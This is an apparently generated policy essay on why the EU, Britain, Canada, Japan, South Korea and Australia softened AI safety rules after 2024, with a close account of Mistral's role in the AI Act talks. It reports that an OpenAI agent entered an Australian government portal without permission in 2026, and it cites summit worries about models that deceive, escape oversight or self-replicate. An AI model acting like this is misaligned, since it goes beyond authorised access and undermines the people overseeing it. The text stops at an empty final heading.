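# Causes of the shift from AI safety to growth among US allies after 2024

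## What changed in allied AI policy and how its causes can be tested

In 2023 and 2024, most close US allies planned or passed rules to limit the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). From early 2025, most of them delayed, dropped or softened those rules and made economic growth and wider use of AI by businesses and public services the main aims of policy. The causes of this shift are disputed. The allies concerned are the European Union (EU) and its member states, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

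Much of the earlier safety policy survived the shift. Europe's AI law is still in force, and government scientists still test new models. In the second half of 2026, Australia and Canada also turned back toward binding rules. An explanation therefore has to cover both why so many governments moved the same way within about a year and why some moved so much further than others.

### The summits, the institutes and the AI Act

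Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and its possible dangers. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and Geneva will host the next in 2027. The emphasis moved from testing and risk to investment and adoption. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), placed the turn at Paris. An analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes a more gradual shift that had already begun in Seoul. The difference matters because a shift that began in Seoul would predate the American election of 2024 by more than five months. Summit declarations are not binding, so they are better evidence of the mood among governments than of what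 those governments went on to do.

Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies whose scientists test new models for dangerous abilities such as skill in cyberattacks. In early 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that later became its institute, and the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea announced their own (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The British body, AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal power to demand a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release. The minister for AI had made a similar point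 a month earlier in a statement to Parliament, describing weeks of work with the companies and the American government to keep that access (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Allies rely on American companies for most frontier models, for much of their computing power and for early testing. This dependence is relevant to several of the explanations below.

The EU's 2024 AI Act goes much further than voluntary testing and imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and most of its other obligations fall into two sets.

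One set covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or border control, and AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. A company that sells such a system must, among other things, manage its risks, document how it works, train it on suitable data and make sure a person can oversee it. The other set covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

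In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the high-risk duties but not the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new high-risk dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* stresses that the amendments do not change the Act's risk-based structure.

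### Six governments, before and after

| Government | Safety measure by the end of 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with binding duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Act in force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Britain | Promise of binding duties on developers of the most powerful models (July 2024) | No such law; business secretary rejected one on 6 December 2026 |
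| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, before Parliament from 2022 | Bill lapsed in January 2025; new bill on chatbot companies introduced in June 2026 |
| Japan | Voluntary G7 code of conduct for developers, from Japan's 2023 presidency | 2025 law to promote AI research and use, with no penalties for companies |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
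| Australia | Proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings (September 2024) | Proposal dropped in December 2025; new binding rules announced in November 2026 |

Before Britain's Labour government promised binding duties, its Conservative predecessor had already examined the case for new responsibilities on developers of highly capable models in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a paper from the science and technology ministry (DSIT). The Canadian bill of 2026 would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, as Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, whereas the lapsed bill dealt with high-impact AI systems in general. Australia's new rules are not yet law. Despite the headline of *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) puts the legislation in early 2027.

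Only the EU and South Korea had passed binding statutes by the end of 2024, and commentators whom Kraus quotes already thought the Korean one "far more innovation-friendly" than the AI Act. The other governments had bills, proposals and promises, which are much easier to drop, so it is hard to say how far each country moved. Britain has no frontier AI law, but it gave up only a plan. The EU kept its law, but to delay part of it, it had to get an amendment through the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Japan had so little binding regulation to give up that its retreat would look small on any measure.

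### Six explanations

Several of the explanations below could apply to the same government at once, but they predict changes at different times and in different places.

- Trump's return. Donald Trump won the election of November 2024, and the new administration opposed foreign rules on American technology companies and threatened tariffs over them. If fear of that pressure drove the shift, allies should have changed course after the election, and those that lean most on American trade, protection and AI models should have moved furthest.
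- The DeepSeek shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones and apparently much cheaper to train. Governments may have concluded that latecomers could still catch up, or that China was about to win. Either way the change should be sudden, within weeks of the release, and strongest in countries with AI developers or large computing plans of their own.
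- Economic stagnation. Years of weak growth left governments in search of a remedy, and AI looked like one. A cause of this kind works slowly, so the arguments for lighter rules should appear well before 2025, and the most sluggish economies should have gone furthest.
- National champions. A national champion is a domestic company that a government protects or promotes for the country's sake; in AI the usual example is Mistral, of Paris. Here policy should turn when the company becomes important, whatever is happening in Washington, and countries without such a company should hardly turn at all.
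- Fading attention. Warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe filled the news in 2023. They may since have lost salience, which is the attention that the public, the press or officials give an issue (people can stay just as worried while it falls). In that case attention should have dropped before policy changed, and policy should have changed most where attention dropped most.
- Industry lobbying. Companies asked for delays, exemptions and voluntary rules. If they succeeded, the changes should follow their campaigns and resemble their requests. The largest should come where costly duties were about to take effect, which in 2025 meant the EU above all.

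Dates alone cannot separate the possible causes, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, and the Paris summit opened three weeks later.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the explanations:

1. Did the cause come before the decision?
2. Did decision-makers name it, in public or in private?
3. Did countries more exposed to it move further?
4. What happened when it weakened or returned?

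The order of events can rule out a cause but cannot establish one. Britain published its AI growth plan on 13 January 2025, before R1 was released, so R1 cannot have prompted it. Many other events, including Trump's election, came before the plan, and timing alone cannot show which of them, if any, prompted it.

Officials' statements are more direct evidence, though ministers prefer reasons that sound good. A reason is more credible if it embarrasses the speaker or if officials also give it in private. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a BBC interview on 6 December 2026 in which Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, said he feared that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Citing *The Guardian*, Constantin adds that officials have a similar fear about AISI's early access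 to American tools. Governments dislike admitting such weakness, and the public and private reasons agree, so the testimony is some evidence of why the government refused to pass a law in December 2026. Showing that the same fear also held up the British bill in 2025 would require evidence from that year.

Comparing countries is difficult because there are few cases and several possible causes can be present in the same country. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, has had years of weak productivity growth, and has its own language model developer, Cohere, in Toronto. A Canadian retreat from AI safety policy therefore fits at least three explanations about equally well. Australia is a more useful case because it dropped its guardrails without having a frontier developer to protect.

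The fourth test is probably the most informative when events allow it. They did in 2026, when a series of AI incidents brought the old warnings back into the news while Trump was still president. If a government returned to binding rules under those conditions, fear of Washington cannot have ruled them out entirely. It is less clear how much the news attention contributed, since a real incident also gives officials new evidence about the risk.

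It also helps to distinguish a decision's trigger, which explains its timing, from its underlying causes, which explain why the government was ready to make it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without permission, and Mills identifies this breach as the trigger for the new rules that ministers announced on 10 November. But Australian officials had already proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024. That earlier work may be part of why the breach led to plans for a regulator, when another government might only have sent a written complaint. A decision can therefore have both a recent trigger and an older underlying cause, and evidence for one does not rule out the other or make it unimportant.

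### Kraus's ranking of the causes

In an August 2025 essay in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, Kraus tries to weigh several causes together. Kraus puts the Trump administration first, then lists geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success in no particular order.

The case for ranking Trump as the main cause is that the United States went from sponsoring international work on AI risk to opposing it. Under President Biden it sponsored much of this work. The G7's code of conduct, for example, drew heavily on promises that AI companies had made to the Biden White House. After Trump took office in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. An executive order in February 2025 set out plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign actions that harm American companies,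 such as digital services taxes, and the administration lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. Kraus infers that leaders who wanted calmer relations with Washington became more hesitant to push AI policies it disliked. The argument depends on this inference, but Kraus says only that leaders "may" have become more hesitant and cites no official who gave this as a reason.

Kraus then argues that Trump alone cannot explain the shift, and the evidence for this is stronger because it rests on dates. France began planning its summit and questioning a proposed EU directive on AI liability well before the American election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, although it had proposed extending the Act to such models only 18 months earlier.

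Kraus attributes the intervening change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the commercial rush that followed. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Larger companies also lobbied, and they could point to fast-growing revenue and signs that workers were becoming more productive. The war in Ukraine showed how AI could help an army. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States held roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent. Governments that shared the rest had reason to fear that caution would leave them further behind.

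This account does well on timing but is weaker on the other three tests. Kraus lists many countries that changed course but does not compare how exposed each was to each cause, so ranking Trump first is an informed judgement that others could dispute without getting a fact wrong. The essay also predates the EU's delay and the incidents of 2026, so the fourth test was not yet available. It does not treat two of the six explanations, stagnation and fading attention, as separate causes, and it mentions DeepSeek only as a spur to American rivalry with China.

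France's change of position in 2023 shows that a leading ally was ready to put growth ahead of precaution a year before Trump's election and more than a year before R1. But one government's shift in 2023 cannot explain what half a dozen did from 2025. France also got only part of what it wanted, since the AI Act passed in 2024 still included duties on general-purpose models.

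## Mistral and the objections of France, Germany and Italy to the AI Act, 2023 to early 2024

France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI a year and a half before it opposed them. In the spring of 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use, which made the draft hard to apply to AI without a particular purpose. Slovenia, which held the presidency before France, had suggested leaving most of this AI out of the Act, but France suggested including it.

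The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), the French text of 13 May 2022, covered general-purpose systems that other companies might use for high-risk purposes. The makers of these systems would have had to manage risks, train the systems on suitable data, document them, and make them accurate and secure. The same duties would have applied to open-source systems, which anyone can download and modify.

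The French presidency's proposal was milder than it sounds. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith, and small and medium-sized companies were exempt. The EU generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees, so the text would probably have exempted Mistral, which had 22 in its first year. A presidency also drafts on behalf of all the governments, so the text is imperfect evidence of what France wanted for itself. France did reverse its position in 2023, but the duties it had proposed earlier would have applied mainly to large companies, and most of those in this field were American.

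### How Mistral gained a hearing in Paris

Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) traces Mistral to the summer of 2022, when Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a co-founder of the French health insurer Alan, was telling computer scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He first planned a non-profit backed by the French state. He then teamed up with Arthur Mensch and two AI engineers from Meta, and they founded Mistral as a company instead in April 2023. It trains large language models and released its early ones openly.

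Cédric O (the surname is a single letter) was among Mistral's first advisers and shareholders. He had been President Emmanuel Macron's adviser on the digital economy and then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, the month of the French text. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), from a French parliamentary inquiry, he was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, through his consulting firm, and advised it on public affairs until February 2024.

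Mistral's influence grew in stages over a few months, beginning with state investment. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, took part in the €105 million funding round of June 2023, and the digital minister publicly congratulated the company. The investment gave the French state a financial interest in Mistral as well as a political one. Electron Libre, a French news site, reported that the bank also joined the second round that year and kept both amounts confidential.

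Mistral gained access to officials almost as quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. Mensch and O sat on the French prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI. Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a policy based on it the next. He did not say that the policy concerned the AI Act, so his remark is better evidence of access than of influence over the Act.

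O then presented a cost to Mistral as a loss to the country. According to Kraus, he warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. He also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies said that the Act endangered Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to supply important technology without depending on foreigners. A minister who accepts that argument can oppose a rule on behalf of one small company and sincerely describe this as defending national independence.

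Whether O changed his mind when he changed jobs is disputed. As a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America's. Under oath in May 2026 he told the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all and that the rules he objected to had entered the negotiations only in September 2023. That date is hard to accept for general-purpose AI as a whole, since France's own text covered it in 2022 and the European Parliament had added duties on developers in June 2023. The date is more plausible for the narrower rule that O criticised most, which was absent from the French text and imposed duties based on the computing power used to train a model, whatever its use.

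According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

Mistral was less hostile to the Act at first. In July, the Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reported that the company meant to comply fully with the coming Act, and suggested that doing so might even help it compete with richer American rivals. By November, Mensch was publicly arguing against any rules on models.

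### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Germany's candidate was Aleph Alpha, a language model developer with funding from the software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch. Fortune (2023) described the German government as the developer's enthusiastic champion. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and in August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at the cabinet's retreat.

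The link between company and government is better documented in Germany than in France, because the campaign group LobbyControl obtained Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers. The company wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI but not the models. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, took the same position in November. According to The Decoder, he told Reuters that Germany had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top.

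The match does not prove that Aleph Alpha persuaded anyone. The Commission's original draft also regulated uses, so a German official could have reached this view from reading it. But the company gave ministers who already leaned that way a German example and a reason to use their political influence on the point. Some of them were looking for such a reason. In April 2023, an internal economics ministry memo had recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the wide press coverage.

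### The joint paper of November 2023

Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, was working on a two-tier compromise, with light duties for all foundation models (then the usual term for general-purpose models) and stricter ones for the most powerful. In early November, France and Germany led opposition to the compromise, and the Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the two governments argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. An adviser to one German member of the Parliament said that when he left the room, he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10 percent at most.

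On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposing "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing matters such as the model's size, intended use, limits, and bias and security test results. Codes of conduct would cover the rest. A new public body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. No penalties would apply at first, but the EU could consider them after further study if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct this.

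The three governments mainly argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it. Mensch made the same argument that month, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, by comparing models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though criminals can write malware in it. The comparison's weakness is that a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program, whereas a trained model already has abilities and biases that its developer put there, often unintentionally. A hospital or bank that builds on the model can do little about them and may be unable to find them.

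Digital SME, a network of small technology companies, made a practical version of that objection. According to DW, it warned that self-regulation of models would shift the work of compliance to the many smaller companies that build products on them. If France and Germany had only wanted to lower costs for business, they would have had reason to listen to these companies, which far outnumbered the model developers. They sided with the developers instead, as the national champion explanation predicts.

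Two other facts fit that explanation less well. Italy signed the paper without having a developer of comparable standing, so its government must have had another reason. The three governments also opposed having two tiers, although the stricter tier would at first have applied to Mistral's American rivals, OpenAI and perhaps Google. Mistral may have expected to reach that tier before long.

The other governments could not ignore these objections. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government on their side to block the law.

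### What the December deal contained

Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments provisionally settled the question after a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, and agreed on the whole Act two days later. Agence Europe reported that the result on foundation models was close to a Commission proposal that lay between Spain's tiers and the codes of conduct the three governments wanted.

| Subject | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
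|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Codes of conduct and a compulsory model card | Binding duties |
| Penalties | None at first | Part of the law |
| All general-purpose models | Model card on size, uses, limits and tests | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Most capable models | No separate tier | Extra duties to test for serious risks and reduce them |
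| Open models | No special treatment | Exempt from the documentation duties unless among the most capable |

The three governments lost on both points of principle, since the Act's duties are binding and it has two tiers. Mistral did much better on the details, because the threshold for the most capable models, 10^25 operations in training, was high for the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed models of this kind. Corporate Europe Observatory said in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only one. A single run on that scale would have used up much of the money Mistral had raised in June 2023.

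The treatment of open models suited Mistral even better. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as lobbying overtly for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral. The Act's exemption, which the joint paper had not requested, removed the heaviest paperwork for the kind of model Mistral was then known for. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, as European Commission guidelines (2025) confirm.

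DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral* reports that days after the deal, Macron criticised its rules on foundation models in a speech in Toulouse and held up Mistral as an example of "French genius". The companies were happier. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited late improvements. Their satisfaction is probably the best measure of the result. Mistral and Aleph Alpha got duties they could accept, and the Parliament lost most of the heavier ones it had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. It is impossible to know whether those heavier duties would have killed Mistral, and O had an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat.

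### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, before the Parliament had given the Act its final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million, a small sum, and agreed to offer Mistral's models to its customers and give the company access to computing power. The deal was embarrassing because Mistral had asked for lighter rules so that Europe could have an AI industry independent of the American giants, and it would now train and sell models on Microsoft's servers. Jacobin (2024), a socialist magazine, wrote that the deal undercut the company's "David-versus-Goliath story".

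Green members of the European Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether Mistral and Microsoft were already negotiating their partnership while the Act was under discussion. He reported that people involved in the talks on the Act had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end. The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

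None of this shows that Microsoft directed Mistral's campaign. The Americans could have gone quiet because two European governments were already making their case, and Mistral, which was short of computing power, had good reason to approach Microsoft anyway. But the deal does undermine the assumption that a national champion's interests are the same as the nation's. Lighter rules for foundation models helped both Mistral and the companies Europe was trying to depend on less.

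### Mistral's demands in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025 Mensch had stopped describing the Act as a serious threat. He still thought it premature and too focused on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported that he considered it "in a workable state" and worried more about Europe's fragmented market. In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Mistral's decision suggests that it did not consider these duties intolerable, although it also joined a call that summer to pause the Act.

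Mistral was also becoming a European champion as well as a French one. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, invested €1.3 billion in the company at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch said under oath that Mistral had 1,000 employees, that it would spend €1 billion on research and development that year, and that American venture capital firms held less than 30 percent of its shares. A later funding round raised the valuation to $24 billion, according to Landauro's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. A company of this size can afford to train models far above the Act's threshold, so the tier that spared it in 2023 no longer protects it much.

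Mensch told the same inquiry that five people at Mistral worked on complying with the AI Act and with data protection and copyright law. He said this was tedious but feasible for a company of Mistral's size, and that the same burden would frighten someone starting out. He spent more of the hearing arguing that governments should buy European AI, approve data centres faster and reserve electricity for them. In February 2026, he had told the EU's competition commissioner that electricity and good data were the keys to competition (Comte and Crofts, 2026).

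Trump's return seems to have strengthened this appeal. Mensch said in March 2025 that events in the United States had been a wake-up call for Europe to build its own AI, and O told the inquiry that the European debate on independent cloud computing was advancing mainly thanks to Trump. The two causes are harder to rank separately because American pressure made a European champion more valuable to the governments that had one.

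The EU's later retreat was nearly the opposite of what Mistral's allies had asked for in 2023, which suggests that the company did not dictate European policy. They had wanted strict rules on uses and light ones on models. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses and left the duties on models in place. O, who by then ran a company making AI tools for education, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially where children were concerned, although the rules would not help his business.

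### Governments without a champion

Britain, Canada and Australia all changed course later without a company in Mistral's position, though Cohere makes Canada a partial exception. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and Australia has no comparable company. South Korea is also a problem for an explanation based on domestic AI companies, because its National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2024 even though Naver and LG build large language models there.

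The explanation can be widened to cover governments without a champion, which may loosen their rules in the hope of growing one or attracting one from abroad. But the cause is then a general desire for growth and investment, which almost every government has, and there is no longer a reason to expect countries with champions to move first and furthest.

Even in France, the explanation fits 2023 better than 2025. Mistral already existed and had Macron's support when EU governments approved binding duties on general-purpose models in 2024. Its presence helps explain why those duties were lighter than the Parliament wanted, but something else had to change before the same governments were willing to reopen a law they had just passed.

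## Whether warnings of catastrophe lost attention, 2023 to early 2026

Negotiators settled the AI Act at the end of 2023, a year in which leading figures in AI had warned that the technology might cause human extinction. In the spring a prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, and by late May, as Kraus recounts, the head of OpenAI was warning of extinction. Senior figures in the field also backed a Center for AI Safety statement that asked governments to treat the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

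By early 2025 some observers thought these warnings had become less persuasive. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a commentary on the Paris summit, reported with approval that "doomsayers have lost influence". If so, governments may have become willing to reopen their rules because the fear that had prompted those rules was gone.

The claim that warnings of catastrophe lost influence could mean that the public worried less, that the press wrote less about catastrophe, or that officials stopped acting on the warnings, and each of these requires separate evidence.

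### Polls in Britain, France and Germany

Britain has the best series of comparable answers. The pollster YouGov repeatedly asked adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5 percent chose robots or AI. The share was 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in mid-2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). No other cause was chosen more often in the second of those polls than in the first. Over about the same period, support for government contingency plans against threats from AI rose by 20 points, to 64 percent. The samples were of ordinary size for a national poll; one in 2022 had 1,747 adults.

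Answers to this question follow the news closely. In January 2022, 43 percent chose nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61 percent did. The 17 percent for AI may therefore reflect a few weeks of headlines, and it could easily have fallen once the headlines stopped.

Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in July and August 2024 what might cause extinction, and only 9 percent named AI. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the difference cannot show a decline because these respondents had no list to choose from, and people pick an item from a list more readily than they think of it themselves. The 9 percent figure is probably a better guide to how many people had the idea in mind without a prompt.

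In December 2025 YouGov polled two samples of about 1,200 British adults. Three quarters were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29 percent who were very concerned. It is easy to express concern about something that might happen eventually, and there is no earlier figure for the same question. Still, the result suggests that the public had not stopped worrying. YouGov also asked people how their trust in AI had changed over the past year, which partly makes up for the missing comparison. Twenty-four percent trusted it less, 20 percent trusted it more, and half reported no change.

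Polling from France and Germany better supports the idea that worry faded. Kraus cites Ipsos polling in which optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose by 10 points in each country between 2022 and 2024. But the question was about products, and a person can find a chatbot useful while fearing what future AI might do. The period also includes 2023, when the warnings were loudest, so optimism and alarm may have grown together.

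The research publication Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The polls from these three countries neither show nor rule out a dip in worry during 2024.

People can worry about AI without considering it a top political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Priorities look similar in Britain, where adults have most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues since October 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026).

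Public attention to catastrophic AI risk may never have been high enough to fall far. Even in 2023, YouGov found that only 17 percent of Britons thought first of an apocalypse when they thought about AI, while about half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

### Press coverage

The best-documented change in the press is an increase in talk of danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software that identifies situations, such as warnings or risks, from the words that signal them. The share of articles about AI with at least one such reference to danger rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT's release to 44.8 percent afterwards. The measure is rough, because only about 48 percent of the passages on risky situations mentioned AI as part of the situation. References to "AI risks" that did not explain the risks also became more common.

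Most of this coverage was probably not about extinction. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), human coders sorted Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risks increased most, and those on long-term risks increased modestly. One article on long-term risks accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Most articles made no argument about risk, and at least one argued that Sweden had to invest in a data-driven economy or fall behind other countries.

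Both studies came out in 2024, so neither can show what happened to coverage when governments changed course. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analysed a larger set of 12,385 articles on AI's negative impacts. Almost two thirds came from American outlets, with *Forbes* and *Fortune* supplying the most, so the set is a poor guide to what ministers in Canberra or Berlin were reading.

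The answer also depends on whether one measures the number of alarming articles or their share of coverage. Several studies reviewed in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found a sharp rise in AI coverage overall. If most of the new articles were about products and stock prices, catastrophe could take up a smaller part of the coverage while the number of warnings stayed the same or grew.

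*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, makes the strongest claim of a decline. It concludes that a robust debate on long-term safety soon gave way to talk of rapid innovation and competition between states. This interpretation is probably right about what a small elite chose to emphasise, but the study does not measure how much space newspapers gave to warnings of catastrophe.

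Businesses, meanwhile, were writing about AI risk far more. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of companies' annual reports mentioning it rose from 9.8 percent in 2023 to 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. These reports warn investors about dangers to the company, so the figures have little bearing on attention to extinction warnings. But they do suggest that attention to AI's risks in general was growing, even if attention to the most extreme risks was not.

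### What governments wrote, from Bletchley to New Delhi

For officials, the record covers the whole period. The table compares the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the leaders' text in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from Paris. It also includes the G7 (2025) leaders' AI statement from Kananaskis, Canada, with its annex, and the AI Impact Summit's (2026) New Delhi declaration. The counts include uses in names and compounds, such as "AI Safety Summit" and "risk-based".

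| Statement | Who agreed to it | "Safety" | "Risk" or "risks" | Main danger described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 12 | 18 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 8 | 4 | A broad range of risks, mostly unspecified |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nearly 60 countries and the EU, without the US or Britain | 4 | 1 | Harm to the integrity of information |
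| G7, June 2025 | 7 countries | 0 | 1 | Disruption and exclusion in developing countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and the EU, with the US and Britain | 0 | 0 | None beyond "potential security aspects" |

The length of the texts does not explain the fall, since the G7 statement is longer than the Bletchley declaration. The G7 statement does mention harm, but mostly as "negative externalities", an economist's term for harm to third parties, which it uses four times. The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

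Counting the word "risk" in the Seoul leaders' statement exaggerates how far the summit moved from Bletchley. The leaders used the word only four times, but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement that used it about 20 times. The ministers' statement was also much more specific than the Bletchley declaration. The ministers mentioned models that could help terrorists to make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, escape oversight or copy themselves without permission. They planned to define thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

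The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. That is better evidence of a retreat than any count, because the governments had set themselves a task and the next summit's statement did not take it up. An early draft included a commitment to monitor progress on the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported that in the final version governments merely "note" those promises. The final version also dropped the reference to the work of the international network of safety institutes.

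The weaker wording was already in the version the Council of the EU (2025) sent to member states' governments on 7 February, so it cannot have been a reaction to JD Vance's speech in Paris four days later. Drafters may still have hoped that milder language would win American support. The US refused to sign anyway, which left the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia with a statement that contained very little about severe risks. The Australian government presented the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

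Changes in who hosted and who signed explain part of the trend. Britain had invited governments to a summit to discuss safety, whereas India wanted to spread access to AI and get as many endorsements as possible. The New Delhi text had to be acceptable to Russia, China, Iran and the United States. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft, dated eight days before the summit, that already lacked the words "risk" and "safety". CEPA noted that the declaration creates no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability, and saw this as a compromise needed to get so many signatures.

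The G7 allows a cleaner comparison because its membership did not change. In 2023 its code of conduct advised developers to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. In 2025, as Kraus points out, its leaders mentioned neither biological threats nor deepfake fraud. But the US had changed presidents in between, and a joint statement can include only what every member will accept. The allies were willing to sign the 2025 text alongside Trump, but it does not show what they would have written without him.

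By mid-2025, officials had largely stopped mentioning catastrophe in their joint statements, but several governments continued to prepare for it in ways these statements leave out. They kept testing frontier models, and the EU and South Korea brought binding duties into force.

### Proposed reasons for the decline

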